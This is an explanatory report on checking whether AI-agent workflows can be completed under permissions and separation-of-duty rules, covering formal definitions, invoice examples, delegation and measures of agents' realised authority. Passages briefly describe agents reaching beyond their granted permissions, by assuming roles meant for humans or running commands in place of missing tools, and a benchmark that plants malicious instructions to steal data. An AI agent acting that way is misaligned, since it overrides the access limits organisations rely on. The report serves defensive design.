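# Checking whether an AI agent workflow can be completed under its permissions and separation-of-duty rules

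## What the check asks and where it comes from

The workflow satisfiability problem (WSP) in computer security asks whether the available people can finish a piece of work under the rules that govern it. A workflow is a set of steps with an order among them. An organisation decides who may perform each step, then adds rules that link steps, such as one that bars whoever enters an invoice from approving it. The workflow is satisfiable if the organisation can assign a permitted person to every step without breaking any of these rules. Researchers first posed the problem for human staff. It also arises when the steps are performed by AI agents, which are programs built on language models that call other software to carry out a task, because organisations now give these agents their own permissions.

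### Permissions, scopes and agents

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes permissions, grants and approvals. A permission covers one specific operation or access. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is explicit confirmation, by the user or a reviewer, that a sensitive operation may go ahead. Whoever holds permissions is a principal, which *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines as an entity that receives authorisations and to which the system attributes their use. A principal can be a person or an agent.

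The standard advice for granting permissions is least privilege, which means that each principal should hold only the permissions its task requires. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) traces the formal version to the 1970s. For an agent, an administrator usually applies this advice by attaching a scope, which is a limited set of permissions. Large software vendors publish their scopes in machine-readable tables. Google's tables list the scopes that permit each operation. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) counts 23,852 operations in these tables, across 517 programming interfaces.

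Least privilege does not always single out one scope. To read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use either a scope that allows 286 operations across 10 services, including some that write data, or a read-only scope that allows 565 operations across 27 services. Xu shows that neither scope contains the other, so which one grants less privilege depends on what the administrator fears. The choice also affects which other workflow steps the agent could perform, which is information that the workflow satisfiability problem (WSP) takes as input.

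Unlike an ordinary program with the same permissions, an agent makes requests that nobody wrote down in advance. The user states a goal, and the agent chooses the tool calls, their order and when the task is done. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that this breaks the assumption, made throughout sixty years of access-control design, that trusted code fixes the set of requests. This affects the WSP less as long as the organisation still fixes the steps. An agent may improvise how it enters an invoice, but entering the invoice is still one step with one performer. It becomes a problem for the WSP when the agent also decides what the steps are.

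### Separation and binding of duty

A separation-of-duty rule requires different principals to perform two given steps. The idea comes from accounting. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces its spread to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and then to industry guidance on agents. Microsoft's guidance, for example, recommends using several agents when a process crosses a compliance boundary, and cites financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

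The rule exists so that one dishonest person cannot commit the fraud alone. Wang and Li explain this in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (2007), and add that two spouses satisfy the rule but may collude far more readily than strangers. An organisation that cares about fraud may therefore have to require that the two performers have no conflict of interest, which is stricter than requiring two different people.

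Binding of duty, the opposite rule, requires the same principal to perform both steps. In the purchase-order example in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (Karapetyan and Gutin, 2021), whoever raises the order must also sign for the goods. In Wang and Li's university example, the account manager who reviews a grant proposal must also submit it.

Both rules apply within a single run of the workflow. A clerk may enter one invoice and approve another, but may not do both to the same invoice. Because the clerk may properly hold both permissions, a list of permissions cannot reveal a violation by itself, and the system has to record who did what in each run. Some agent software builds in separation of duties. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime in which an agent can issue grants to the child agents it creates but never to itself, and an optional pattern in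 which the agent that builds a program cannot run it.

### The formal definition

An instance of the WSP has four parts:

- a finite set of steps, S;
- a set of principals, U;
- for each step s, an authorised set Auth(s) ⊆ U, containing the principals who may perform s;
- a set of constraints, C, each of which involves at least two steps.

An assignment is a function π from S to U, so it assigns exactly one principal to every step. It is valid if every constraint in C holds and π(s) belongs to Auth(s) for every step s. The research literature calls a valid assignment a valid plan. The WSP is the problem of deciding whether at least one valid assignment exists.

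For two steps s and t, separation of duty requires π(s) ≠ π(t), and binding of duty requires π(s) = π(t). Karapetyan and Gutin define a constraint more generally, as a set of steps T together with a list of the permitted ways of assigning principals to T. An assignment satisfies the constraint if its choices for T appear on the list. This definition also covers rules on more than two steps, such as "at least three different principals across these five steps". *An Algebraic Approach to the Analysis of Constrained Workflow Systems* (Crampton, 2004) treats rules on pairs of steps as relations between users, such as "different", "the same" or "different people in the same department".

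This definition omits the order of the steps. If every step has to happen and the rules only compare performers, the order doesn't affect whether a valid assignment exists. Workflows with branches need more care because some steps may not happen.

In this basic form of the check, adding a principal to an authorised set while leaving the constraints unchanged never invalidates an existing assignment, because that assignment still passes every test. An organisation can therefore widen its permissions without losing any way of finishing the work, but adding a constraint can remove some ways and never creates new ones.

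### How sensible permissions can leave the work stuck

Suppose a payment must be entered, approved and released, and two agents, P and Q, may each perform all three steps. The organisation requires a different principal for each step. Each step has two candidates, but all eight ways of assigning P and Q to the steps use one agent more than once, so no valid assignment exists.

A reviewer who checks the permissions and rules one at a time will find no error in this set-up. Each permission matches a job that the agent is there to do, and each of the three separation rules is standard practice. Any two of the rules can be satisfied together. For example, without the rule that separates entering from releasing, P can enter, Q can approve and P can release. The workflow cannot be completed because of how the permissions and all three rules combine. Wang and Li make the general point that a set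 of users may hold every authorisation a workflow needs and still be unable to complete it.

Security engineers commonly sort failures into those of confidentiality (someone learns what they should not), integrity (someone changes what they should not) and availability (legitimate work cannot proceed). An unsatisfiable workflow is a failure of availability, because the organisation's own rules stop the work from finishing, even though no secret leaks and no forbidden payment goes out. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) describes this outcome as amounting to a denial of service, a term usually used for attacks that knock a system offline.

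In *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, dos Santos and Ranise (2017) describe a running workflow in which nobody may take the next step. An administrator can cancel the run, which stops the business, or grant somebody an extra permission, which violates the policy that the organisation meant to enforce. The survey treats this as a conflict between business continuity and business compliance, and concludes that the best remedy is to prevent the situation from arising. Bergé, Crampton and colleagues, in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, describe the same tension in terms of resources, which an organisation must protect and also keep available to the people whose duties depend on them.

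The temptation to grant an extra permission is probably stronger with agents, because widening a scope takes only a configuration change, while hiring a second approver takes weeks. This is a reason to run the check before deployment, when both the rules and the scopes can still be changed.

### The invoice workflow

The running example is a small accounts-payable process with five steps and three agents, A, B and C, each with its own scope.

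| Step | Work | Authorised set | One assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | register supplier | {A, B} | A |
| s2 | enter invoice | {A} | A |
| s3 | approve invoice | {A, B} | B |
| s4 | release payment | {B, C} | C |
| s5 | reconcile account | {B, C} | B |

Four separation-of-duty rules apply:

- **s1 ≠ s3.** An agent that could both register a supplier and approve its invoices could invent a supplier and pay it.
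- **s2 ≠ s3.** No agent approves an invoice that it entered.
- **s3 ≠ s4.** Approving a payment and releasing the money fall to different agents.
- **s4 ≠ s5.** The agent that released the money does not check the account afterwards.

The last column of the table assigns steps s1 to s5 to A, A, B, C and B. Each agent is in the authorised set for its step. A registers the supplier and enters the invoice, and B approves the invoice, so s1 ≠ s3 and s2 ≠ s3 hold. C releases and B reconciles, so s3 ≠ s4 and s4 ≠ s5 also hold. The assignment is valid, so the workflow is satisfiable. A can perform both s1 and s2, and B can perform both s3 and s5, because no rule separates those pairs.

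An auditor might object to B performing both s3 and s5, because an approver who also reconciles the account is in a good position to hide a bad approval. The organisation could respond with an optional fifth rule, s3 ≠ s5, which the assignment A, A, B, C, B breaks. That assignment is one of sixteen that respect the authorised sets. The fifth rule looks as sensible as the other four, but only a search or a proof can settle whether any of the other fifteen assignments satisfies all five rules.

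### From office software to a named problem

The problem comes from workflow management systems, which route the steps of a business process to the staff who perform them. Dos Santos and Ranise date the first work to a 1997 paper by Bertino and colleagues. The usual reference is the 1999 journal article by Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*. They expressed the rules as logic programs, and five years later Crampton still rated their approach the most sophisticated in the field.

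Crampton defined the rules independently of any particular computing machinery. He treated a constraint as a relation between the users who perform two tasks, which let him ask about satisfiability in general terms. He asked whether any run of a workflow can complete, and whether a run already under way, with performers fixed for some steps, can still complete. He also asked whether one could build a reference monitor, the component that allows or denies each request, that refuses exactly those requests that would leave a later step with no permitted performer. The check before deployment answers only the first question, so a workflow can pass it and still get stuck because of an unlucky early choice of performer. In 2005 Crampton published another paper on reference monitors for workflows, which is the source of the purchase-order example that Karapetyan and Gutin reuse.

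In a 2007 conference paper, extended for a journal in 2010, Wang and Li studied workflow satisfiability as a computational problem under its present name. They showed that the problem is hard in general but manageable when there are few steps and the rules only require that steps be performed by the same person or by different people. They also introduced resiliency, which is whether a valid assignment is still possible when some users are absent. A steady stream of algorithms followed, and by June 2017 dos Santos and Ranise had counted 78 relevant papers.

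Nearly all of this work is about human staff. Dos Santos and Ranise include software agents in their definition of a workflow, but as tools that act on behalf of a responsible person. An administrator cannot duplicate an employee, so the theory did not need to define what makes two users different. The mathematics applies unchanged to agents, since U can be any set. The older literature largely leaves open what an organisation may put into U, and when two members of U are distinct in a sense that would deter fraud.

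### Published work on AI agents

A search on 6 December 2026, with ten arXiv queries and one open-web query, found no paper that applies the WSP by name to language-model agents. A search this small can easily miss a paper that uses the idea under another name or mentions it only in passing.

Some agent researchers do cite the older theory. Chen and colleagues cite work on separation of duty from 1987 onwards, and Parisel cites Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri (1999) as relevant where permissions are supposed to add up to a feasible workflow. Parisel's own method flags groups of agents whose combined permissions could let them jointly do more than anyone intended. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also cites the 1999 article. It describes a system that examines each tool call as it comes and blocks any that goes beyond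 the authority carried forward from earlier accepted steps. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find free slots in a calendar, and the system stops the agent from going on to search the user's email. Parisel's method and this system both address the risk of agents doing too much, whereas the WSP concerns the risk that a group of agents may be unable to complete the workflow.

That risk does appear in agent research, though usually as a side issue. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) observes that an agent confined to its own service identity may lack the authority to complete a workflow, while one that inherits all of its user's authority violates least privilege. *Internet of Agentic AI* (2026) defines when a coalition of agents can feasibly execute a workflow, and the definition depends on whether the rewards give every member a reason to take part.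 *Agentproof* (2026) checks the graph of an agent workflow before deployment for dead ends and missing human sign-offs. *FAVA* (2026) is closer in technique, because it gives a constraint solver the capabilities that an agent's actions require and the policy that limits them, and the solver reports whether the two are compatible. However, that policy governs where data may flow, and *FAVA* does not consider which agent performs which step.

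The closest related work is *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents whose permissions run out with use. The paper examines whether an application's declared workflows will still complete after somebody edits the permissions. In its opening example, an agent must delete two objects, X and Y (relabelled here to avoid confusion with the agents above). It has one permission to delete Y and, next on the list, one permission to delete X, and the system uses the first permission that fits. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either object. This gives the agent more authority, but it can no longer finish the task if it deletes X first, because that uses up the widened permission and the one that remains does not cover Y.

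This cannot happen in the basic WSP, where a wider authorised set never removes a valid assignment, because WSP permissions are reusable and Agenra's are not. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested their checks on 51 permission changes that they wrote themselves. The checks certified all 21 changes that left every workflow completable and none of the 30 that broke one. They acknowledge that how often real administrators make such changes is unknown. They do not mention the WSP in their discussion of related work, and their method does not choose among several principals for a step. An organisation whose agents hold single-use permissions would need both kinds of check, because an agent with a valid assignment may already have used the permission its next step requires.

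## Writing down the steps, branches and loops

The invoice workflow came with its five steps already listed, but in an agent system the steps usually exist only as code. Developers build these systems with orchestration frameworks, software libraries for connecting calls to language models, calls to tools and points where a person signs off. Many frameworks store the connections as a graph, in which each node is a unit of computation and each edge is a permitted move from one node to the next. A program can read the graph without running any agents.

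### Getting the steps out of the code

*Agentproof* extracts such a graph from four frameworks. In LangGraph, developers declare the nodes and edges, so the extractor mostly copies them. In CrewAI, they list tasks, and the extractor makes one node per task and adds edges according to whether the tasks run in sequence or under a manager. Google ADK nests agents inside sequential, parallel and looping agents, and the extractor flattens that tree. In AutoGen, agents take turns in a conversation, and the extractor records who may speak after whom. The graph has eight kinds of node (entry, exit, tool, language model, router, human, subgraph and pass-through) and four kinds of edge (direct, conditional, parallel and loop).

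These nodes need editing before they can serve as the steps of the WSP. A CrewAI node is a task, which is close to a step. An AutoGen node is an agent taking its turn, so if one agent both enters and approves invoices, a single node covers both pieces of work and a separation rule cannot be applied between them. Somebody who knows the business process has to split such nodes, and should also merge nodes that together do one piece of work, such as a model call that decides an amount and the tool call that records it. They can remove entry and exit nodes, which do no work, and most routers. But a router that decides whether an invoice counts as low-value is making a decision that an auditor may care about, so it should stay as a step with its own authorised set.

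Human steps need to be checked again after extraction, because the LangGraph extractor recognises them by the word "human" in the node's name and labels any other human step as a language-model call. Copying that mistake into the WSP would authorise agents to perform a step reserved for a person. Apart from this, the extractors recovered every node and edge in 27 test cases, but those cases used simple stand-ins for framework objects, so accuracy on real projects is unknown.

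### What the graph checkers test

Once it has the graph, *Agentproof* runs six checks:

- a run can reach every exit from the entry;
- every node that a run can reach has some route to an exit;
- every node except an exit has an outgoing edge;
- every edge out of a router carries the label "conditional";
- at least one node is human;
- every tool node names its tools.

A stricter version of the human check takes a list of sensitive tools and verifies that every path to one of them passes through a human node. When a check fails, the checker usually prints a path that leads to the fault. In one example, a developer adds a node that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the node that sends them, so those replies are never sent, and no error appears.

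The tool's developers tested it on 18 workflows they had written themselves. Five had structural defects and ten lacked a human step when the policy required one, which the paper reports as 27% and 55%. The developers deliberately included typical defects, so these percentages don't show how often real workflows are faulty. Some of the ten were also low-risk jobs that arguably need no human. The structural checks are fast enough to be practical, taking about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. The 18 workflows had only 5 to 12 nodes each.

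Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, started instead from faults that developers had reported. They collected 861 reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 of them as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how someone put the workflow together. Only about a quarter of these were visible in the shape of the graph. The others depended on how steps behave. For example, two parallel steps can write to the same variable, so that one result overwrites the other. Their analyser, APSIS, therefore labels the graph with information about behaviour, such as a step's required inputs and its role, and searches it for twelve fault patterns.

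Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows, each paired with its corrected version. They included only reproducible faults that leave a trace in the graph. APSIS detected 84% of these faults, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With only the patterns for shape, it detected half of the faults. Three language models on the same task caught between 77% and 88%, but they also raised alarms on roughly half to two-thirds of the corrected versions. In public projects outside the test set, APSIS found 36 unreported bugs, of which the maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. This is the best evidence that such faults survive in working code.

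Neither tool checks who may perform each step. The graph in *Agentproof* contains no principals or authorised sets, and a human node means only that some person must act. Two of the twelve patterns in APSIS come closer. One flags a coordinating agent that has its own tools. The other flags two steps that share one agent object in memory, because one step can then corrupt the other's data. If those steps were entering and approving an invoice, this pattern would catch a separation-of-duty breach by accident. But none of the twelve compares a step with a list of permitted principals or tests a separation rule.

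In the payment example with agents P and Q, the graph is a straight line from entering to approving to releasing and has no structural flaw, yet no valid assignment exists. A workflow can also have a valid assignment and still fail because a run halts at an unconnected node. It makes sense to run a graph checker first and then solve the WSP on the repaired graph.

### Branches

The basic WSP requires a performer for every step. A run of a workflow with branches skips some steps, so methods that assign a performer to every step no longer apply directly, as dos Santos and Ranise point out. They sort the published methods into those that handle only sequences, those that add parallel steps, and those that also support branches and loops.

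*Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability* (Crampton and Gutin, 2018) handles branches by listing the sets of steps that a complete run can contain. In its purchase-order example, only orders above a certain value need a second signature on the delivery note, so a run has five or six steps. Each set, together with the rules that apply to its steps, is an ordinary WSP. The workflow is *weakly satisfiable* if at least one set has a valid assignment and *strongly satisfiable* if all of them do. Crampton and Gutin expect organisations to want strong satisfiability, since otherwise some paths can never finish.

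Suppose that invoices above €10,000 in the invoice workflow need a second approval from A or B, and that whoever gives it must not have entered the invoice or given the first approval. Small invoices still go through as before, but large ones cannot be completed because A has to enter them, which leaves B for the first approval and nobody for the second. The workflow is therefore weakly but not strongly satisfiable, and a trial run on small invoices would not reveal the problem.

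Listing the sets can take a while, because each branch point multiplies the number of possible sets. Crampton and Gutin prove that 15 steps can yield up to 243 different sets, and 30 steps up to 59,049. A workflow reaches those numbers only if each run contains about a third of the steps, so each check is small. For a given number of steps, their worst case is still the workflow with no branches.

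When a language model picks the branch, the modeller cannot safely rule out any branch. Chen and colleagues assume a router can choose any of its known targets, and *Agentproof* follows every conditional edge. A WSP check for agents should do the same and require a valid assignment on every path in the graph. This will occasionally raise a false alarm about a path that the router's conditions never allow.

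*Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* (Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar, 2019) suggests that an organisation might accept a workflow in which at least 99% of the possible runs have a valid assignment, rather than all of them. This percentage can mislead because the paper's algorithms give every possible sequence of steps the same weight and count different orderings of parallel steps as different sequences. A branch that accounts for 1% of the sequences could handle most of a company's invoices. The paper's definition allows other weights, so an organisation with good logs could in principle use observed frequencies, but it would need to adapt the algorithms.

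Even a strongly satisfiable workflow can get stuck, because strong satisfiability checks each path as if the run's path were known in advance. Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2012), in *Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement*, give a small example. Alice or Bob may perform the first step, and only Alice may perform the last. Between these steps the workflow splits into two branches, one requiring the same person to perform both steps and the other requiring two different people. Each path has a valid assignment: Alice twice, or Bob and then Alice. But someone has to perform the first step before the branch is known, and either choice makes one of the branches impossible to complete. Putting the step that only Alice can perform first solves the problem, because the system can then choose the second performer after the branch. So the order of steps, which made no difference in the basic WSP,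 can matter once a workflow has branches. Basin and colleagues call enforcement that prevents runs from getting stuck in this way obstruction-free.

The rules in this example differ between branches, so a plain list of constraints cannot express them. Basin and colleagues express them with a mechanism they designed mainly for loops.

### Loops

A loop repeats steps, so a separation rule has to specify which occurrences of a step it compares. For example, if an approver sends a draft back and another agent revises it, the rule could bar everyone who ever worked on the draft from approving it, or only the agent who revised it last.

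Basin and colleagues settle this with *release points*, which are marked places in the workflow. Under a separation rule between drafting and approving, the system records who has done each step and bars them from doing the other. When the run passes a release point attached to the rule, the system erases that record, which lifts the restriction for everyone. Under a binding rule, whoever does the work first keeps it until the run passes a release point for that rule. To make a rule depend on the branch, a modeller attaches both a separation rule and a binding rule to the same two steps, then puts a release point for a different one of these rules on each branch.

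In a loop, what the rule means depends on where the release point is. Suppose four agents, A to D, may each draft, revise and approve a report. In the first round, A drafts it and D sends it back. In the second round, B revises it and then C revises it again.

| Release point | Whom the rule bars from approving | Who may approve in round two |
|---|---|---|
| before the first draft only | anyone who drafted or revised in any round | D |
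| at the start of each round | anyone who drafted or revised in this round | A, D |
| before every draft or revision | whoever made the latest revision | A, B, D |

A run that obeys one version of the rule also obeys every version in the rows below it. The third version gives weak protection because B could rewrite the whole report, let C correct a comma, and then approve it. Under the second version, A could still approve a report that contains a false figure from A's own first draft.

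Clearing the record can still be right. In the main example of Basin and colleagues, a bank values the collateral for a loan. One employee computes the market value and another checks it. If the computation has to be repeated, the checker may do it, as long as someone else checks the new result. That person can be the employee who did the first computation. This is reasonable if each round starts the valuation from scratch. Agents that revise a document normally build on the earlier text, so the safer default for them is to compare all rounds.

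Loops often add little difficulty to the WSP. An assignment that is valid for a single pass stays valid however many times the loop runs if every principal keeps the same steps in every round, because no principal ever ends up on both sides of a separation rule. Basin and colleagues use this idea in a simplified version of their check, which ignores release points and looks for one fixed performer per step. If the check finds an assignment, the workflow can always be completed with it, but if the check fails, switching performers between rounds may still make completion possible.

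The shortcut doesn't work when a rule requires different agents for two occurrences of the same step. Suppose every resubmitted invoice must go to a new approver. The invoice workflow then gets stuck in the second round, because B is the only agent that can approve what A entered. For a rule like this, the modeller has to set a maximum number of rounds and write out each round as separate steps.

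No separation rule covers two of the faults that Chen and colleagues describe. In one, a verifying agent always handed the work back to an analysing agent, and a job that should have cost under $50 cost $47,000. In the other, a workflow in a public sample project returned the last revision of a text without sending it back to the reviewer. Such a run can satisfy the separation rule, because no reviewer is also a writer, even though nobody has reviewed the final version. The graph itself has to route every revision back to approval.

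### When the agent plans its own steps

Everything so far assumes that somebody can draw the graph before the work starts. Many agents decide what to do next as they go, so an organisation that uses them still has to define a definite workflow as input to the WSP.

A fixed graph lets the agent choose how to perform a step, and perhaps which branch to take, but not invent steps. Chen and colleagues favour fixed graphs because an agent that coordinates others by free-form prompting may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition. A looser variant lets the agent propose a plan, then freezes the plan and checks it before the first step runs. Some frameworks allow the graph to change during a run, and *Agentproof* proposes either forbidding such changes or verifying the graph again after each one. Replanning after a failure also changes the graph, so it needs a new check.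 Payments have few legitimate variants, so for them a fixed graph is probably worth the lost flexibility. Checking the graph does not check what happens inside each step. If the agent that enters invoices also has a tool for approving them, it can do both within one node, and the graph will show a single step.

Where a fixed graph is too rigid, the organisation can list the types of task that an agent may include in a plan. It can then treat all the types as steps of one large workflow and look for a single assignment that is valid under all the rules at once. This is a better check than confirming that each type has an authorised agent, which was not enough in the case of P and Q. If the rules only compare who performs two different types of task, the assignment covers every plan the agent can build from the list, in any order and with any number of repetitions, because leaving out or repeating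 a task cannot break such a rule. The simplified check of Basin and colleagues has the same property, since it uses only the set of tasks and the rules, but it may reject some plans that would have worked.

This approach does not check whether a plan contains the tasks it should. A plan that enters an invoice and releases the payment without any approval violates no separation rule, because there is no approver to compare with anyone. The organisation needs a further rule about which tasks must occur and in what order. *Agentproof* can monitor such rules while agents run, and one of its sample policies requires a review and then a sending step after every draft. Rules that count people also need separate treatment, because "at least three different principals" fails on any plan with only two tasks.

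Finally, the organisation can limit the number of actions in a plan, which makes the set of possible plans finite. With five task types and at most ten actions, there are about 12 million possible sequences. If the rules only compare who performs the tasks, order does not matter and a checker needs to consider only 3,002 combinations. If the plan has release points, order matters and the checker must consider the sequences again. A limit is most useful for rules about repeated tasks, such as the one that requires a fresh approver each time, and it also stops runaway loops. The list of task types is still necessary because the limit does not restrict what the actions are. The limit also does not guarantee that the workflow can finish within it. For example, an agent can use up its ten actions with the invoice entered and approved but the payment not yet released, even though an authorised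 agent was available for every remaining step.

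## Working out which agents can perform each step

The WSP takes as given an authorised set of agents for every step, but organisations rarely keep such lists. They attach permissions to agents, and somebody has to work out which steps those permissions cover. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2012) notes that in practice nobody will write out the sets for human staff, and points to a model by Wang and Li from which a program can derive them. In that model, the organisation assigns users to roles and roles to steps, and a user may perform a step if any of their roles covers it. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) infers the sets for a purchase-order workflow this way.

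### From permissions to authorised sets

An agent usually gets its permissions from its scope, so the derivation starts from two lists: Need(s), the permissions that step s requires, and Perm(a), the permissions that agent a holds. The authorised set contains every agent that holds everything the step requires:

Auth(s) = {a : Need(s) ⊆ Perm(a)}

One suitable role is enough in Wang and Li's model, but an agent that lacks even one required permission cannot finish the step. These permissions would produce the authorised sets of the invoice workflow:

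| Permission | Steps that need it | Agents that hold it |
|---|---|---|
| edit suppliers | s1 | A, B |
| view suppliers | s2 | A, B |
| create invoices | s2 | A |
| view invoices | s3, s4 | A, B, C |
| approve invoices | s3 | A, B |
| send payments | s4 | B, C |
| view bank statements | s5 | B, C |
| edit ledger | s5 | B, C |

An agent can perform a step if it appears in every row that mentions the step. Step s2, entering an invoice, has one row for looking up the supplier and one for creating the invoice. B appears only in the first, so the authorised set is {A}.

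The middle column is the hardest to fill in. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* tells developers to know which interfaces their application calls and which permissions each call requires, but an agent's calls depend on how it decides to do the work. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant preparing a report from internal records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service. Using the hosted service requires an extra permission because the records leave the organisation. Delivering the report requires another, since permission to read a document does not include permission to send it.

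A step with several possible methods therefore needs a list of permissions for each method. An agent belongs in the authorised set if it holds all the permissions for at least one method. This rule is slightly optimistic, because the agent may keep trying a method for which it lacks permission and never find the one that would work.

Cloud platforms can help with the right-hand column. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes a tool on Amazon's cloud platform that analyses all of an organisation's access policies and reports each possible path from a user or role to a chosen resource. Each report covers one resource, so a step that touches three resources requires finding the users and roles that appear in all three reports. The reports would not include permissions inside a separate accounting package.

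Some steps will have no authorised agent. Microsoft bars agents in Entra Agent ID, its identity system for agents, from many powerful roles, including Global Administrator and User Administrator. It also blocks certain permissions, such as full control of all user accounts, which even an administrator cannot grant to an agent. Any step that needs one of these roles or permissions must have a person in its authorised set. Microsoft expects the list of allowed roles to change, so authorised sets may need revising.

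### When an agent acts for a user

An agent can work under its own authority or on behalf of a user, and this changes what counts as Perm(a). When it works under its own authority, only its own permissions matter. When it acts for a user, most current designs let it do only what both of them may do. Microsoft calls the result the effective permission:

Eff(u, a) = Perm(u) ∩ Perm(a)

Suppose Dana, an accounts clerk, starts a run of the invoice workflow and all three agents act for her. Dana holds every permission in the table except the one for approving invoices. A and B both hold that permission, but neither can use it on Dana's behalf, so the authorised set for s3 changes from {A, B} to the empty set and the workflow cannot be completed. Adding a fourth agent with every permission in the table would not help, because it could not approve invoices for Dana either.

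If every agent acts for the same user and each step has one list of required permissions, intersecting each agent's permissions with the user's leaves a step's authorised set unchanged if the user holds every permission the step needs, and empties it otherwise. The run can therefore finish only if the user holds the permissions for every step, including both entering and approving invoices. Many organisations avoid giving one person that combination. They will have to run some steps on behalf of another user or under an agent's own authority, and compute each authorised set from the pairing of user and agent that will perform the step.

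The set of authorised agents also depends on who delegates to whom, because each agent added to the chain can remove more permissions. In a demonstration by Red Hat, the enterprise software company, permissions correspond to departments, and the system grants only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain. Bob may read Finance and Admin documents, an agent called summarizer-tech covers Finance and Engineering, and another called reviewer-ops covers Engineering and Admin. If Bob delegates directly to reviewer-ops, it can read Admin documents. If he delegates to summarizer-tech, it can read Finance documents. But if summarizer-tech then asks reviewer-ops for a second opinion, reviewer-ops can read only public documents, because no department is common to all three.

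Which agents can perform a step can also depend on the time. In *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), an agent may use a resource only if it has an active session in the right part of the organisation and a chain of delegation that starts from a user with access. In the paper's example, a user delegates to an agent for one hour, after which the agent loses access. If an invoice waits overnight for approval, such a delegation could satisfy the check in the afternoon but expire before the agent needs it. The paper's system can list the agents that currently have access to a given resource, which is close to an authorised set, but the check must use the agents that will have access when the step runs.

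Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, splits a scope into resources R, action types A, data classifications D and prohibited combinations of actions X. At each handover the system combines the scope of the delegating party with that of the agent receiving the work:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions shrink and prohibitions accumulate along the chain. Listing the authorised agents for each step can miss the effect of these prohibitions. For example, an organisation might allow agents to read confidential documents and to send external email, but forbid both in the same session so that no agent can leak a document. A workflow that needs both actions in one session cannot finish, even though every step has an authorised agent. Assigning the two steps to different agents does not help, because the record of earlier actions covers the whole session. The modeller therefore has to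 include the prohibition as a constraint on the workflow, in addition to the set of authorised agents for each step.

Such limits can also prevent agents from completing legitimate work. In Muruaga's tests on 949 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in agents' tasks, the system eliminated the planned data theft but reduced the share of legitimate work the agents completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

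### Why the settings are not enough

Even careful intersections start from the permissions written in the settings, which can differ from what an agent can do, and sometimes the agent can do less. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity. Publishing an agent gives it a new identity, and the shared identity's permissions do not carry over. An authorised set worked out during development may therefore include an agent that has no access in production until somebody assigns its permissions again.

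Agents can also do more than their own settings suggest. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns that an agent may be able to switch into a role meant for a human and use that role's permissions. Someone who checks only the agent's original role will miss those permissions. Microsoft describes a similar problem with agents that work across email, files, tickets and code. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they allow actions that nobody considered as a whole.

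A list of an agent's tools is also an unreliable guide to which steps it can perform, because an agent can often reach the same result in several ways. An agent without a file-editing tool may still be able to run a command that edits files. The WSP depends on the agent's realised authority, meaning what it can bring about by any available route.

### How AuthorityLens measures realised authority

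*AuthorityLens*, by Chen and colleagues (not the team behind APSIS), is a method for measuring this. It starts with a list of outcomes, called a portfolio, that includes deleting a file outside the agent's working folder and reading a file of credentials. It defines success for each outcome without mentioning any particular tool. Deploying software, for example, requires the running application to change, so updating the code in storage does not count.

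For each outcome, the method finds the groups of principals that can bring it about. A group is a *minimal sufficient coalition* if its members can achieve the outcome together, but not if any one of them drops out. In the paper's example, a bank wants to compensate a client. The outcome is the money reaching the client's account, and requesting or approving the payment is a contribution. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition exists. If the case handler can pay directly, the case handler alone is a coalition. If a reviewer must approve the payment, the only coalition is the two of them together.

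Agents can start other agents while they work, so the principals present may change. The method therefore collects the minimal coalitions from every situation that a given configuration allows. If X is the portfolio and X_C is the set of outcomes that at least one coalition can achieve under configuration C, three measures follow:

- **System Authority** is the share of the portfolio that the system can achieve: v = |X_C| / |X|.
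- **Authority Separation** is the average number of principals required. If m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, then m̄ = (1 / |X_C|) Σ m(x), summed over the outcomes in X_C.
- **Principal Authority** describes one principal, p. If d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes p, then a(p) = (1 / |X|) Σ 1/d(p, x), summed over the whole portfolio. An outcome adds zero if no minimal coalition includes p.

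A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, and 1/3 if it needs two. It scores nothing for joining a group that could achieve the outcome without it.

Chen and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode, three coding agents that edit files and run commands for developers. Their portfolio, Agent-599, has 599 outcomes in seven themes and 46 categories. The largest theme, files and content, has 146 outcomes, and 62 outcomes concern applications and business records. The researchers inspected the source code of specific versions of each product and ran controlled experiments to confirm that the routes they found worked. They supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, so the results show what is possible when a reviewer agrees.

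### What the coding agents could do

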